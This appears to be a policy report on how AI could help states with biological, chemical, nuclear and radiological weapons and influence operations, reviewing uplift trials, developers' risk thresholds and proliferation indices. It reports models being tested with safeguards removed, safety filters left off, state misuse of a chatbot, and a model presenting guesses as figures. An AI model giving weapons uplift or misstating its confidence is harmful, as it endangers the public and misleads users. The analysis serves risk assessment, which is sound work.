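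A state can also have the right people and use them badly. In a roundtable published by the online forum ISSF, reviewers of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book list the conditions she thinks affect how well knowledge moves through a programme. Internal conditions include how managers organise the work, whether they rely on trust or fear, and whether the team's skills fit together. External ones include foreign help, the state's ability to absorb it, and the priority political leaders give the programme. In the Soviet case, she blames rigid central planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy.

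Iraq had state money, imported equipment and scientists trained abroad. By the 1991 Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but the weapons were crude. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in South Africa's smaller programme and in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors and engineers, according to Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, but its attempted biological attacks failed.

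Secrecy makes all this worse because people who aren't allowed to discuss their work can't teach it to each other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons, so almost any state that wants them has to work in secret.

In her 2013 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Vogel argues that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies concentrated on materials and technology and neglected the people and organisations needed to use them. The agencies also believed an informant who had made up claims about mobile weapons laboratories. Analysts who score countries by counting fermenters and laboratories could likewise neglect the people and organisations needed to use them.

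The historical record is a limited guide. All these programmes worked with the biology of the 1970s to 1990s, and outsiders know most about the ones that collapsed or belonged to states that lost a war. The Soviet Union also did succeed in making weapons. Its difficulties made them slow and expensive to develop, which matters less to a state prepared to wait.

### The case that AI now supplies the expertise

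In their RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge and create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and examine past efforts to document how scientists produce contagious viruses. If such work can be described in writing, a model can learn it from the text and explain it to someone else.

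The Norwegian case is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody counts the people who tried something similar and gave up. It also concerns chemistry, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes mostly about living organisms, which change and die in ways that chemicals do not.

Test results give the argument better support. Much of a laboratory mentor's work is looking at failed experiments and guessing what went wrong. One test of practical virology consists of questions of this kind, with images. Human experts score 22.1 percent on it, and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored 48.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). A model can apparently provide judgement that was thought to come only from laboratory experience.

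Biological design tools are a separate kind of AI that learns from data such as protein sequences to predict what a molecule will do or propose new ones. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They found more than 1,100 tools, scored 57 of the most advanced on their potential for misuse and how easily people could get them, and put 13 in the group of greatest concern. About three fifths of those 13 were fully open for anyone to download.

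The index ranks tools rather than countries. If most of the worrying tools are free, nearly every government can have them, so they explain little of the difference between states. States differ in how many people can use the tools well and in whether they have laboratories to test the results, since a proposed molecule is only a guess until someone makes it.

The two camps partly mean different things by expertise. A model can plausibly diagnose a failed experiment, but it cannot supply manual skill or make a frightened manager report bad news. It might, however, reduce the isolation that secrecy imposes. Scientists in a covert programme cannot call a colleague abroad, but they could consult a model that runs on their own institute's computers. That would ease the handicap that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found strongest in covert programmes. No public evidence shows whether this has happened.

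### What the trials found

RAND published one of the first experiments on these questions in January 2024. Christopher Mouton and colleagues asked teams of three to pose as attackers and plan a biological attack. Some teams had a chatbot and the internet, while others had only the internet. OpenAI ran a trial with GPT-4 the same month, which was unusual in testing both experts and students. Both trials are now dated because they used models far behind current ones.

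Later trials used better models. Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without access to a version of Claude stripped of its safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested novices on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Active Site, a research organisation, put novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025 and gave them harmless tasks that resemble steps in virus research.

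| Trial | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Teams planning for seven weeks | Plans mostly unworkable | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates | Baseline | 0.88 points more accurate out of 10, not significant |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 students | Baseline | 0.25 points more accurate out of 10, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | People planning for two days | 25% | 42% |
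| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | People planning for two days | 25% | 63% |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Novices at a computer | Baseline | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices in a laboratory | 6.6% finished the core tasks | 5.2% finished the core tasks |

AI now helps novices a great deal on written tasks, but in the laboratory the help almost disappeared, roughly as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have predicted. However, the percentages in the last row represent about five people without AI and four with it, far too few to detect even a doubling. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants also used models from mid-2025, and the models of late 2026 may help more.

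Even good written plans contained critical errors, meaning errors that would have stopped the plan from working. Every participant in Anthropic's trial with Opus 4 made at least one. Anthropic also gave people with doctorates a harder virology problem and access to Opus 4.6. Their answers averaged 5.6 critical errors, and the company considered anything above 1.8 enough to rule out the danger it was testing for. The same model beat experts on the image test, so a high score on separate questions is poor evidence that someone can combine the answers into a plan.

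Anthropic says it does not know how far such results apply to a real attacker who works for months. It is unsure how skilled that attacker would be, its tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about tacit knowledge. A trial that followed trained teams through months of laboratory work would address all three problems better than another question set, though it would cost far more.

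### Why a state gains differently from a novice

Results on novices are a poor guide to how much AI would help states, partly because skilled groups have less room to improve their scores. Anthropic set its alarm level for the planning trial at 2.8 times the control group's score. The control group scored 25 percent, so the alarm level was 70 percent, which Opus 4 nearly reached. Suppose a group of weapons scientists scored 60 percent without AI. Even a perfect score with AI would be only 1.67 times as high, well below the alarm level. Trials designed to detect whether AI makes novices competent can't show whether it makes a competent team faster or more inventive.

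A novice lacks background knowledge, practice, a laboratory and colleagues. AI makes up well for the missing knowledge and partly for the missing practice. The novice still has to get materials and equipment without attracting attention, which a government can do through its own institutes.

A small group of trained scientists probably gains more. In September 2026, Anthropic published the results of an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with fewer safeguards than its general product. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the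 specialist teams on every measure.

If that result holds for weapons work, a state with many good biologists and no weapons specialists can close much of the gap in planning. But five teams is a very small sample, and no one was required to grow anything.

A state programme that already employs specialists has less to learn from AI. Panels of experts rated how much the same model helped them, using a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means that it provides rare insight of the sort a world-leading expert could give. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

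Experts do have one advantage as users. Mythos 5.1 made overoptimistic plans, got quantities wrong by factors of ten and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it usually caught these errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic staff scientists who tried to design a harmful agent as a test also found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions, and their plans were only marginally feasible. GTG-1002's hackers also got false findings from Claude, but a hacker can test a password in seconds, while a biologist may need weeks to discover a mistake.

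For a state, then, the main gain may be time. Results for the newer Mythos 5.2, which thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from Anthropic's November document on the model, include an estimate of it. Graders thought that reproducing what teams had produced in 16 hours would take 15 working days without the model. With eight-hour days, that is about seven and a half times as long. (No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so much of the time saved went into plans that would not work.)

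Suppose a weapons programme takes eight years, two of them spent on reading, analysis and design, and AI makes that work seven and a half times faster. The programme now takes a little over six years. That is a real gain, but experiments, production and testing still take up most of the time. AI would save more time if better designs also meant fewer failed experiments, as people who stress biological design tools expect.

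### Where developers draw the line

When deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protections, most AI companies start by considering whether it could help novices. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its "High" level at meaningful help for people with basic training to create known threats. Its "Critical" level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

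Anthropic's safety policy once named states explicitly. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the development capabilities of "moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). It has since rewritten that threshold twice.

| Policy version | Who gets the help | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially raise their development capabilities |
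| February 2026 | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams backed by experts | Significantly help them make and use weapons far worse than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 |
| July 2026 | A well-resourced team | Stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, for weapons that could match COVID-19 or exceed it |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the current wording, which is largely unchanged since May 2026. Its example of a well-resourced team is one with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. "A small number" of specialists means hundreds. The comparison is with a world where the team has only the best AI models of 2023.

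This describes a small state programme, a rich terrorist group or a private venture equally well, but not the Soviet programme or any modern institute that already has the specialists. Such an institute doesn't need a model to stand in for them, so a model could take years off its work without crossing the threshold, read literally.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, a blogger who reviews these documents in detail, objects that the new threshold considers only whether AI can replace scarce expertise and leaves out other ways it could help. That objection is fair if the threshold is meant to cover states. Anthropic says it made the change to more closely track the threat it worries about, and its policy says it focuses on teams that are realistic for actual attackers. Replacing a specialist is also easier to test than "significantly help", because an exercise can compare teams with and without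 one.

The wording affected the verdicts. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not substantially help groups that were already well resourced, and rated the risk from new kinds of weapon as low but very uncertain. In June it judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the revised threshold either, but called this judgement much less clear. It added that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

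Under February's wording, that sentence would have nearly amounted to an admission that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. It might still not have been enough, because the February threshold also required weapons far worse than COVID-19, and the June statement gives no scale. The sentence is more relevant than the verdict to an analyst interested in states.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, and then about Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. For Mythos 5.1, it cited weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still kept the wider restrictions on biology research that it introduced with Mythos 5.

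MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says this decision depends heavily on exercises with people. These are slow and expensive, so samples are small, and one harsh or generous expert can change the result. The reviewers knew of no automated test for the threshold newer than one from May 2026. thezvi agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but asked what score would have changed it. Anthropic has not made that clear.

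Safeguards can stop a model from helping a state only if they are switched on. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not cover about 133 million chats with contractors over the eleven months to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company changed its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from very low but not negligible in February to "low, but still not negligible" by September.

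### Which states have programmes to speed up

In its April 2025 report on compliance with arms control treaties, the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and that Iran still intended to do research for one. It could not determine whether China had eliminated the programme that US officials believe it once had. Russia, China and Iran reject these findings.

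These are judgements about treaty obligations, and the public version includes little of the evidence. An analyst can use them to decide whether a programme exists, but not to score Russia at 80 and North Korea at 40, because they contain almost no information about a programme's quality.

In their softer 2026 threat assessment, the intelligence agencies judge that China, North Korea and Russia probably retain the knowledge and capability for such weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* summarises the same assessment as noting that several states likely maintain active offensive programmes, which AI could accelerate. The difference between retained knowledge and an active programme is large for a country score, because an active programme keeps its teams together, while a dormant one loses tacit knowledge as people retire.

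There is some evidence that state institutions use AI for biology with possible military value. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes biological misuse. The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026) reports that investigators examined 30 days of use linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for military use. In one case, users described their virus research as civilian, but the request came from a military research facility.

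That is evidence of access and interest, but it does not show that any of these institutions was building a weapon, since the same experiments can be used to develop a vaccine. Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give this assurance about its current models.

### What a score for biological weapons should count

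Trained biologists deserve the most weight, and former weapons specialists deserve somewhat less than they used to get. The crop disease exercise suggests that AI can make a good generalist nearly as useful as a specialist for planning, but someone still has to recognise the errors in the models' output. Middle-ranking states with strong civilian biology and no weapons programme may gain the most from AI, because they have the training but lack the experience. For malware, by contrast, the NCSC expected the middle group to gain least.

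An uninterrupted programme still adds a lot to a state's total capability. It provides years of practice, production staff and test results, all of which trials on paper leave out. A reasonable indicator is whether the same institutes have kept working with the same teams, which is easier to find out than how much their scientists know.

Laboratories and equipment are a bottleneck for a small group but are less useful for distinguishing between states, since most countries with a pharmaceutical or vaccine industry have suitable facilities. It makes more sense to treat them as a minimum requirement than to give them a large weight. A state without them should score low whatever else it has, but a tenth laboratory should add little to the score. Free design tools should count for almost nothing. Access to a strong model without safeguards should count for something, and for more than it would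 have in 2025.

If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, management explains much of the difference in results between programmes with similar budgets, but outsiders can hardly observe it until a programme ends and its scientists talk. Analysts who leave management out should at least widen their error margins for secretive and highly politicised governments, whose programmes may be much weaker than their budgets suggest.

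A score of this kind would put several countries that have renounced biological weapons near the top. Many more countries have laboratories and biologists than want to use them for weapons. Political leaders decide whether to have a programme at all, and their choices also shape its research, testing and production, as Smithson argues from the Soviet, Russian and Iraqi cases in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*.

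### Why chemical weapons need different weights

Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale from 1983, but its biological weapons never got past crude munitions. Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent, but its biological attempts killed nobody. In each case, the same leaders ran both programs with the same management faults and had more success with chemical weapons. Iraq's biological effort started in earnest later, which explains some of the difference, but tacit knowledge also seems to be a lower barrier for chemical weapons, which armies were already making in industrial quantities during the First World War.

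Quantity is a higher barrier. Chemical agents don't multiply as living ones can, so a state has to manufacture the full amount, and armies have used them by the tonne. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. A state therefore needs precursors (the ingredients of the final product) and plants that can handle dangerous materials. Iraq bought much of both from foreign companies. In response, a group of governments began coordinating their export controls in 1985, forming what is now called the Australia Group.

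A large domestic chemical industry deserves the most weight here, because it can supply precursors, plants and engineers, and can hide military production among civilian orders. Dependence on imports should lower a state's score, and it makes the state more vulnerable to export controls. AI doesn't change either factor very much. It could help engineers run a plant or look for a different supplier, but it does not produce the chemicals.

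AI is already good at the design stage. In an experiment published in 2022, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug discovery model so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. In less than six hours, the model proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, none of which the company made. A state that already has effective chemical weapons has little use for thousands of untested candidates, unless it wants a weapon that defenders would not expect.

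The three experts who tested Mythos 5.1 disagreed about its value in chemistry. Two rated it as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0, which means no useful information beyond textbooks and a simple web search. Three ratings are too few to settle the disagreement, and their average would not reflect any of the experts' views.

Anthropic gives chemical weapons a lower priority than biological ones. It reasons that an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities a chance to notice. In the same document, it sets aside nuclear and radiological weapons because access to materials limits them more than knowledge does.

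The argument about smaller attacks applies much better to terrorists than to states. A government with artillery, aircraft and a stockpile can launch many attacks at once and doesn't have to hide them. The State Department has found Russia, Iran, Myanmar and Assad's Syria in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and US officials said in 2024 that Russian forces had used a chemical weapon against Ukrainian troops. A state that already has the chemicals and the means to deliver them needs very little help from a language model.

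## Which national capacities matter most for nuclear and radiological weapons made with AI help?

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. For weapons, this is usually highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and hardly anyone can make or buy either. States get the uranium from enrichment plants and the plutonium from reprocessing plants, which separate it from used reactor fuel. Most analysts give these plants more weight than information about how a bomb works, so they expect AI to add little. Others think AI could save a lot of time for states that already have most of what they need.

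### Why fissile material outweighs information

The basic principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades, but only ten countries have built the weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (Herzog, 2020) cites a count of 26 states that tried to develop nuclear weapons or looked into it, but never got them. Some of the 26 decided against building them, so the count is not a failure rate.

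Iraq is a better test because it had money and wanted a bomb. Jacques Hymans (2013) reports in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that it spent about $1 billion over nearly a decade and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make a single bomb within months from a small stock of highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied in the 1970s. That effort also made almost no progress, so having some material was not enough, at least in the short time Iraq had.

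Material also matters because outsiders can watch for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enrichment and reprocessing need large sites or give off detectable traces, while the last stages of building a weapon can happen in small laboratories. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and national spy agencies have therefore concentrated on material.

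Governments also seem to judge each other by the ability to produce fissile material. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2017) examines what states can gain in negotiations from being able to build a bomb. It finds that, among American allies and adversaries over six decades, states that could produce fissile material had the most to gain. This is evidence of what governments believe, and they have been wrong before, as the United States was about Iraq in 2003.

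A language model provides almost no uplift to a country without an enrichment or reprocessing plant, because however good its advice on physics is, the country's scientists will still have no fissile material.

### How AI could shorten a capable state's programme

Allison and Herzog think AI could help with both making the material and the work that follows. A model could do part of the work of scarce specialists. Better simulation could replace some experiments, including tests that outsiders might detect. A state that can design and make more parts at home also needs fewer from foreign suppliers, whose sales other governments monitor. AI companies don't want to help with any of this, but they improve the underlying skills because ordinary scientists and engineers pay for them.

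How much time AI saves a state depends on which job takes longest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state needs eight years to build a plant and produce material, and four years for the rest of the engineering, which it does at the same time. If AI cuts the four years to one, the state still needs eight years. But a state that already has the material goes from four years to one, and other governments have three fewer years to notice and react.

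AI would help a state without fissile material only if it made the plants that produce it easier to build and run. Iraq's experience gives some support to the view that it could. Iraq had facilities and money but still failed, so its shortage of material was partly a shortage of competence, and a model might supply some of that. It could not supply specialised equipment or experience of running a plant. In biology, AI helped novices a great deal on written tasks but hardly at all in the laboratory, and an industrial plant leaves at least as little room for error.

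Montgomery, a sceptic whose work Allison and Herzog discuss, expects states to struggle to fit AI into their nuclear programmes, as many did with earlier complex technologies that needed tacit knowledge. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is already in general use, so states will have people who are good with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists formed the core of the military drone force. The comparison is weak because those hobbyists had already spent years flying drones, and being good with a chatbot doesn't give someone experience of running an enrichment plant.

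Allison and Herzog also model the contest between states that hide weapons programmes and outsiders who look for them. Detection starts with a score of 50 and hiding with 20. Detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis, while hiding improves smoothly as AI and other technologies do. They assume a 5 percent chance each year that some state makes a secret attempt. In the basic version, outsiders catch nearly every attempt while detection is well ahead and miss about 90 percent once hiding is well ahead.

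Each year in which hiding is ahead of detection therefore adds about 0.045 undetected attempts (0.05 times 0.9). With slow AI progress, hiding moves ahead in the seventh year, and the model gives 0.17 undetected attempts over a decade. With very fast progress, hiding moves ahead in the second year, and the model gives 0.40. If states also try more often once they think they can avoid detection, the figure for very fast progress rises to 1.44.

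These results follow from assumptions, and Allison and Herzog offer them as a way to organise the argument rather than as a forecast. One important assumption is the cap of 120 on the hiding score, which represents physical limits such as the supply of material. Without a large new investment, detection never gets above 59, so the cap limits how far hiding can exceed detection but never prevents it from doing so. Someone who thinks material is the bottleneck would set the cap well below 50, and then almost all the undetected attempts would disappear.

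The model also counts undetected attempts, which may not produce a bomb. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's nuclear programme until 1991, but it still failed to produce one.

There is very little direct evidence on these questions. Allison and Herzog found little systematic research on whether language models could help nuclear weapons spread. The Federation of American Scientists lists nuclear and radiological weapons among the dangers that AI could make worse, but warns that policymakers have limited evidence on AI risks generally. Secrecy is part of the reason. The US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024, but the detailed findings stayed secret. For now, the case for giving AI a low weight rests mostly on the history of programmes that had no AI.

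### Jo and Gartzke: seven points for industry

Political scientists have been scoring countries' nuclear capacity since at least the 1980s. They call a country latent if it could build nuclear weapons but has not, and they disagree widely about how many such countries there are. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) collected earlier estimates, which give as many as 69 when they include every country with a civil nuclear programme. Only five qualify if the count is limited to countries without nuclear weapons that can make nuclear fuel in large plants: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands.

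*Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) describes an index that covers 192 countries up to 2002. Jo and Gartzke adapted its seven components from Stephen Meyer's 1984 work. A country's score is the number of components it has.

| Component | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Uranium | Known deposits or past production |
| Metallurgists | Steel or aluminium production |
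| Chemical engineers | Production of common industrial acids |
| Chemical production capacity | Fertiliser production |
| Electronics and explosives specialists | Production of vehicles and of radios or televisions |
| Nuclear engineers | At least three years of running a reactor |
| Electricity | Enough generating capacity, such as 200 megawatts |

This index weights its seven components equally, which is still a choice of weights. Only two of them, uranium and nuclear engineers, are specific to nuclear technology, so five sevenths of the score measures general industry. The chemical industry counts twice, and no component measures whether the country can produce fissile material.

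Jo and Gartzke left out three of Meyer's indicators, including cement production, because almost every country could meet them. They used yes-or-no answers because they saw no clear way to decide how much steel or electricity is enough. That is a fair reason, but a country with one small steelworks then gets the same point as the United States.

They also built the index in other ways, and their results barely changed. Those results concern why states in general seek nuclear weapons. An index can be accurate enough to study that question and still be badly wrong about particular countries, because errors in a few scores have little effect on a pattern across thousands of observations.

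### Fuhrmann and Tkach: one plant is enough

Fuhrmann and Tkach searched public sources for every enrichment and reprocessing plant that any country began to build between 1939 and 2012, and required at least two independent sources for each. They found 241 plants in 31 countries. Their main measure counts a country without nuclear weapons as latent if it has at least one such plant in operation, so it gives all the weight to enrichment and reprocessing.

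This test fits the argument about bottlenecks much better, but it treats very different countries alike. Algeria and Romania had one plant each, while the United States and Russia each built more than a dozen. About 40 percent of the plants were laboratories, the smallest of three size classes. The dataset records each plant's size, so analysts can set a stricter test.

Herzog objects that owning a plant does not mean a country has mastered the technology. Iraq and Libya both count as latent in this dataset, and both failed to build a bomb. He proposes an index of how developed a country's whole civilian nuclear industry is, including the scale of its facilities and its operating experience.

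The data can also omit a secret plant entirely. Of the 31 countries, 21 began at least one plant in secret, and Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that Iran may have had others they did not know about. Such gaps can greatly affect a yes-or-no measure, because finding one plant can change a country's category.

### Smith and Spaniel: weights from data

Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, object that earlier measures treat every indicator as equally informative and ignore measurement error. They estimate each country's nuclear proficiency using item response theory, a method that examiners use to mark tests. Each indicator is like an exam question, and the model estimates from the pattern of answers how informative each question is about a candidate.

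In the standard form of such a model, the chance that a country has a given item is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the country's proficiency, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong countries from weak ones. If a is 3, a country one point below the item's difficulty has about a 5 percent chance of having it, and a country one point above has about a 95 percent chance, so having the item is strong evidence of proficiency. If a is 0.5, the chances are 38 and 62 percent, so having the item is only weak evidence.

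The value of a is in effect the item's weight. Once every item is marked yes or no, the estimate of a country's proficiency depends on the sum of the a values for the items it has. Rarity alone does not increase an item's weight. A rare item found in strong and weak countries alike would get a low weight.

The method also gives a margin of error for each score, so an analyst can tell when two countries are too close to rank. But its weights depend only on which indicators tend to occur together. Steel, fertiliser and electricity occur together because all are signs of an industrial economy, so a model with many such indicators could end up measuring industrialisation. An item that every bomb requires would get almost no weight if every country had it.

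The public dataset, *v_clear_df*, contains Jo and Gartzke's seven components along with reactors, enrichment, reprocessing, nuclear submarines, nuclear tests, weapons programmes and possession of nuclear weapons. A nuclear test is excellent evidence that a country can build a bomb, but it comes too late to be much use as a warning. Including any such column in the model makes the score partly a record of who already has the weapon.

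None of the three measures includes AI. An analyst could add access to AI models as an eighth component or another exam question, but could not estimate its weight from past data, because no country in these datasets built a bomb with the help of a modern AI model.

### Colombia in 2001

Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela all got the highest possible score on Jo and Gartzke's index in 2001. Colombia had run a research reactor and had the required industries, but it had no way to make fissile material. Fuhrmann and Tkach use Colombia's case to argue that the index measures the wrong thing.

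The table compares Colombia with an imaginary country that has enrichment plants, reprocessing plants and all of Jo and Gartzke's components except uranium deposits. The last row illustrates what a statistical model might do, using invented weights of 0.5 for each of the seven components and 3 for each kind of plant.

| Method | Colombia | Country with both kinds of plant but no deposits |
|---|---|---|
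| Jo and Gartzke | 7 out of 7 | 6 out of 7 |
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Not latent | Latent |
| Weighted total (invented weights) | 3.5 out of 9.5 | 9 out of 9.5 |

Jo and Gartzke's index ranks Colombia ahead of the imaginary country because the imaginary country buys its uranium abroad. The plant test and the weighted total both rank Colombia behind, but the gap is smaller in the weighted total, which still gives Colombia more than a third of the maximum score for its general industry. The plant test is crude, but it is probably the best way to tell which country could build a bomb soonest. The other indicators become useful for comparing countries that pass it.

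### Hymans: bad management ruins good programmes

Hymans thinks success depends mainly on whether a country's institutions let scientists and engineers do their jobs, and that capacity measures of this kind miss this. He counts 17 serious nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those took about 17 years. If technical difficulty were the main obstacle, the later projects should have done better, since they had more public knowledge and more suppliers to draw on.

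Money doesn't explain the difference. Average income per person at the start, in 1990 dollars, was $3,773 in the states that succeeded and $5,520 in those that failed. Hymans also doesn't credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with most of the slowdown, because inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had begun long before.

Hymans argues that this is because most of the later projects took place in states where political leaders could easily overrule experts. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's government divided and bullied its scientists until their early enthusiasm wore off. China under Mao Zedong tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting. Hymans credits this apparent exception to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its experts from politics.

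China fits Hymans's point about management but weakens his point about institutions. If one good general can shield a project from a government like Mao's, a country's institutions only loosely predict how any particular project will go. North Korea is also a difficult case for Hymans. Jo and Gartzke date its programme to 1982, and it first tested a bomb in 2006. That 24-year effort was as slow as he would expect, but it did produce a bomb, and the delay may not reassure North Korea's neighbours much.

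The sample is also small, and some programmes ended for political reasons. According to Jo and Gartzke, South Korea stopped in 1975 after the United States guaranteed its protection, and Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing facilities in 1976 under foreign pressure. Any of the ten later projects that ended for political reasons is poor evidence about management.

If Hymans is even partly right, AI will help well-run programmes most. He argues that foreign help has always been available and that well-managed projects can use it to move much faster, whereas Iraq came to depend on suppliers who exploited it. AI is like a cheap foreign adviser who is always available. It could have given Iraq's engineers better answers, but they would still have had to tell their leaders that a favourite plan wouldn't work.

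### What a nuclear score should count

A nuclear score should start with whether the state has fissile material or can produce it. A state with neither should score low, however much steel it makes and however good its AI is. Among the other states, the scale and operating record of the production plants should count for more than the number of plants, because a plant that has never worked properly adds little capacity.

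Engineers and general industry come next. Like AI, they matter most for states that have passed the first test. The score should therefore not add points for AI access alone, since that would reward Colombia for something it could not use. It could instead multiply AI access by access to material, so that AI adds nothing for a state without material. AI's weight should still be modest until there is better evidence than analogies and scenarios.

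Management probably deserves a large weight. It is as hard to observe here as in biological programmes, but analysts could reasonably judge it by the country's record on other big technical projects, such as reactors or rockets.

States with nuclear plants but no weapons have the most to gain from AI. States that already have a bomb gain less, though AI might help them design new warheads. Japan and the Netherlands would therefore score high on uplift, though neither appears to want a bomb. Herzog argues from history that the risk is greatest at a medium level of nuclear development, because states with less developed programs can't build a bomb and those with the most developed programs have already passed up many chances to do so. If he is right, a state's capability score should keep rising with each new plant, but the forecast chance that it will build a bomb should rise and then fall.

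### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry use suitable material, so nearly every government can get some without an enrichment plant. In 1987, scavengers with no expertise took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, and accidentally caused four deaths.

Industry should therefore count for very little in a score for radiological weapons. So should AI, because governments are not held back by a lack of knowledge. Intent does much more to explain whether a state pursues these weapons. Iraq tested radiological bombs in 1987 and then dropped the idea, and a state with an army usually has more effective ways to do damage.

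Access control, meaning how well a country tracks and guards its radioactive material, also deserves a heavy weight. It affects whether thieves, rogue officials or armed groups can get hold of the material, though it doesn't stop a government from using its own stocks. A state that guards its material closely and then hands some to a proxy would still score well, so analysts need to judge intent separately.

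## Which national capacities matter most for AI-enabled influence operations?

To run an influence operation, a state needs a message, a way to reach foreign audiences, and usually a way to hide who is behind it, but no laboratory or enrichment plant. AI can now do most of the writing and much of the arguing, so translators and large teams of paid commenters have lost some of their value. Whether small states gain the most depends on what limited influence operations before AI.

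### Five steps and who supplies them

| Step | What a state draws on | What AI can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audiences | Voter, polling and social media data; people who know the target country | Sorting and profiling, but little of the judgement about what matters locally |
| Producing content | Writers, translators, designers | Nearly all of it |
| Distributing content | State broadcasters, friendly outlets, fake accounts, paid influencers | Running fake accounts, but not finding them a real audience |
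| Persuading people | Agents who can hold a conversation | Most of it in text, once someone is listening |
| Avoiding removal | Spare accounts and websites, middlemen, media that platforms can't take down | Replacing lost accounts and disguising machine-written text |

A state can also pay contractors to run influence operations. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said that generative AI is making it cheaper to enter the market, so many more firms can offer such services. If writing and arguing were the expensive parts, a small state that could never afford hundreds of commenters can now have the equivalent, so it gains more than a state that already employed them.

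Others think that states never lacked material for influence operations. The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI wins debates in experiments but cannot make people listen. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that turning persuasive skill into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. On this view, media networks remain as important as before because they already have people's attention.

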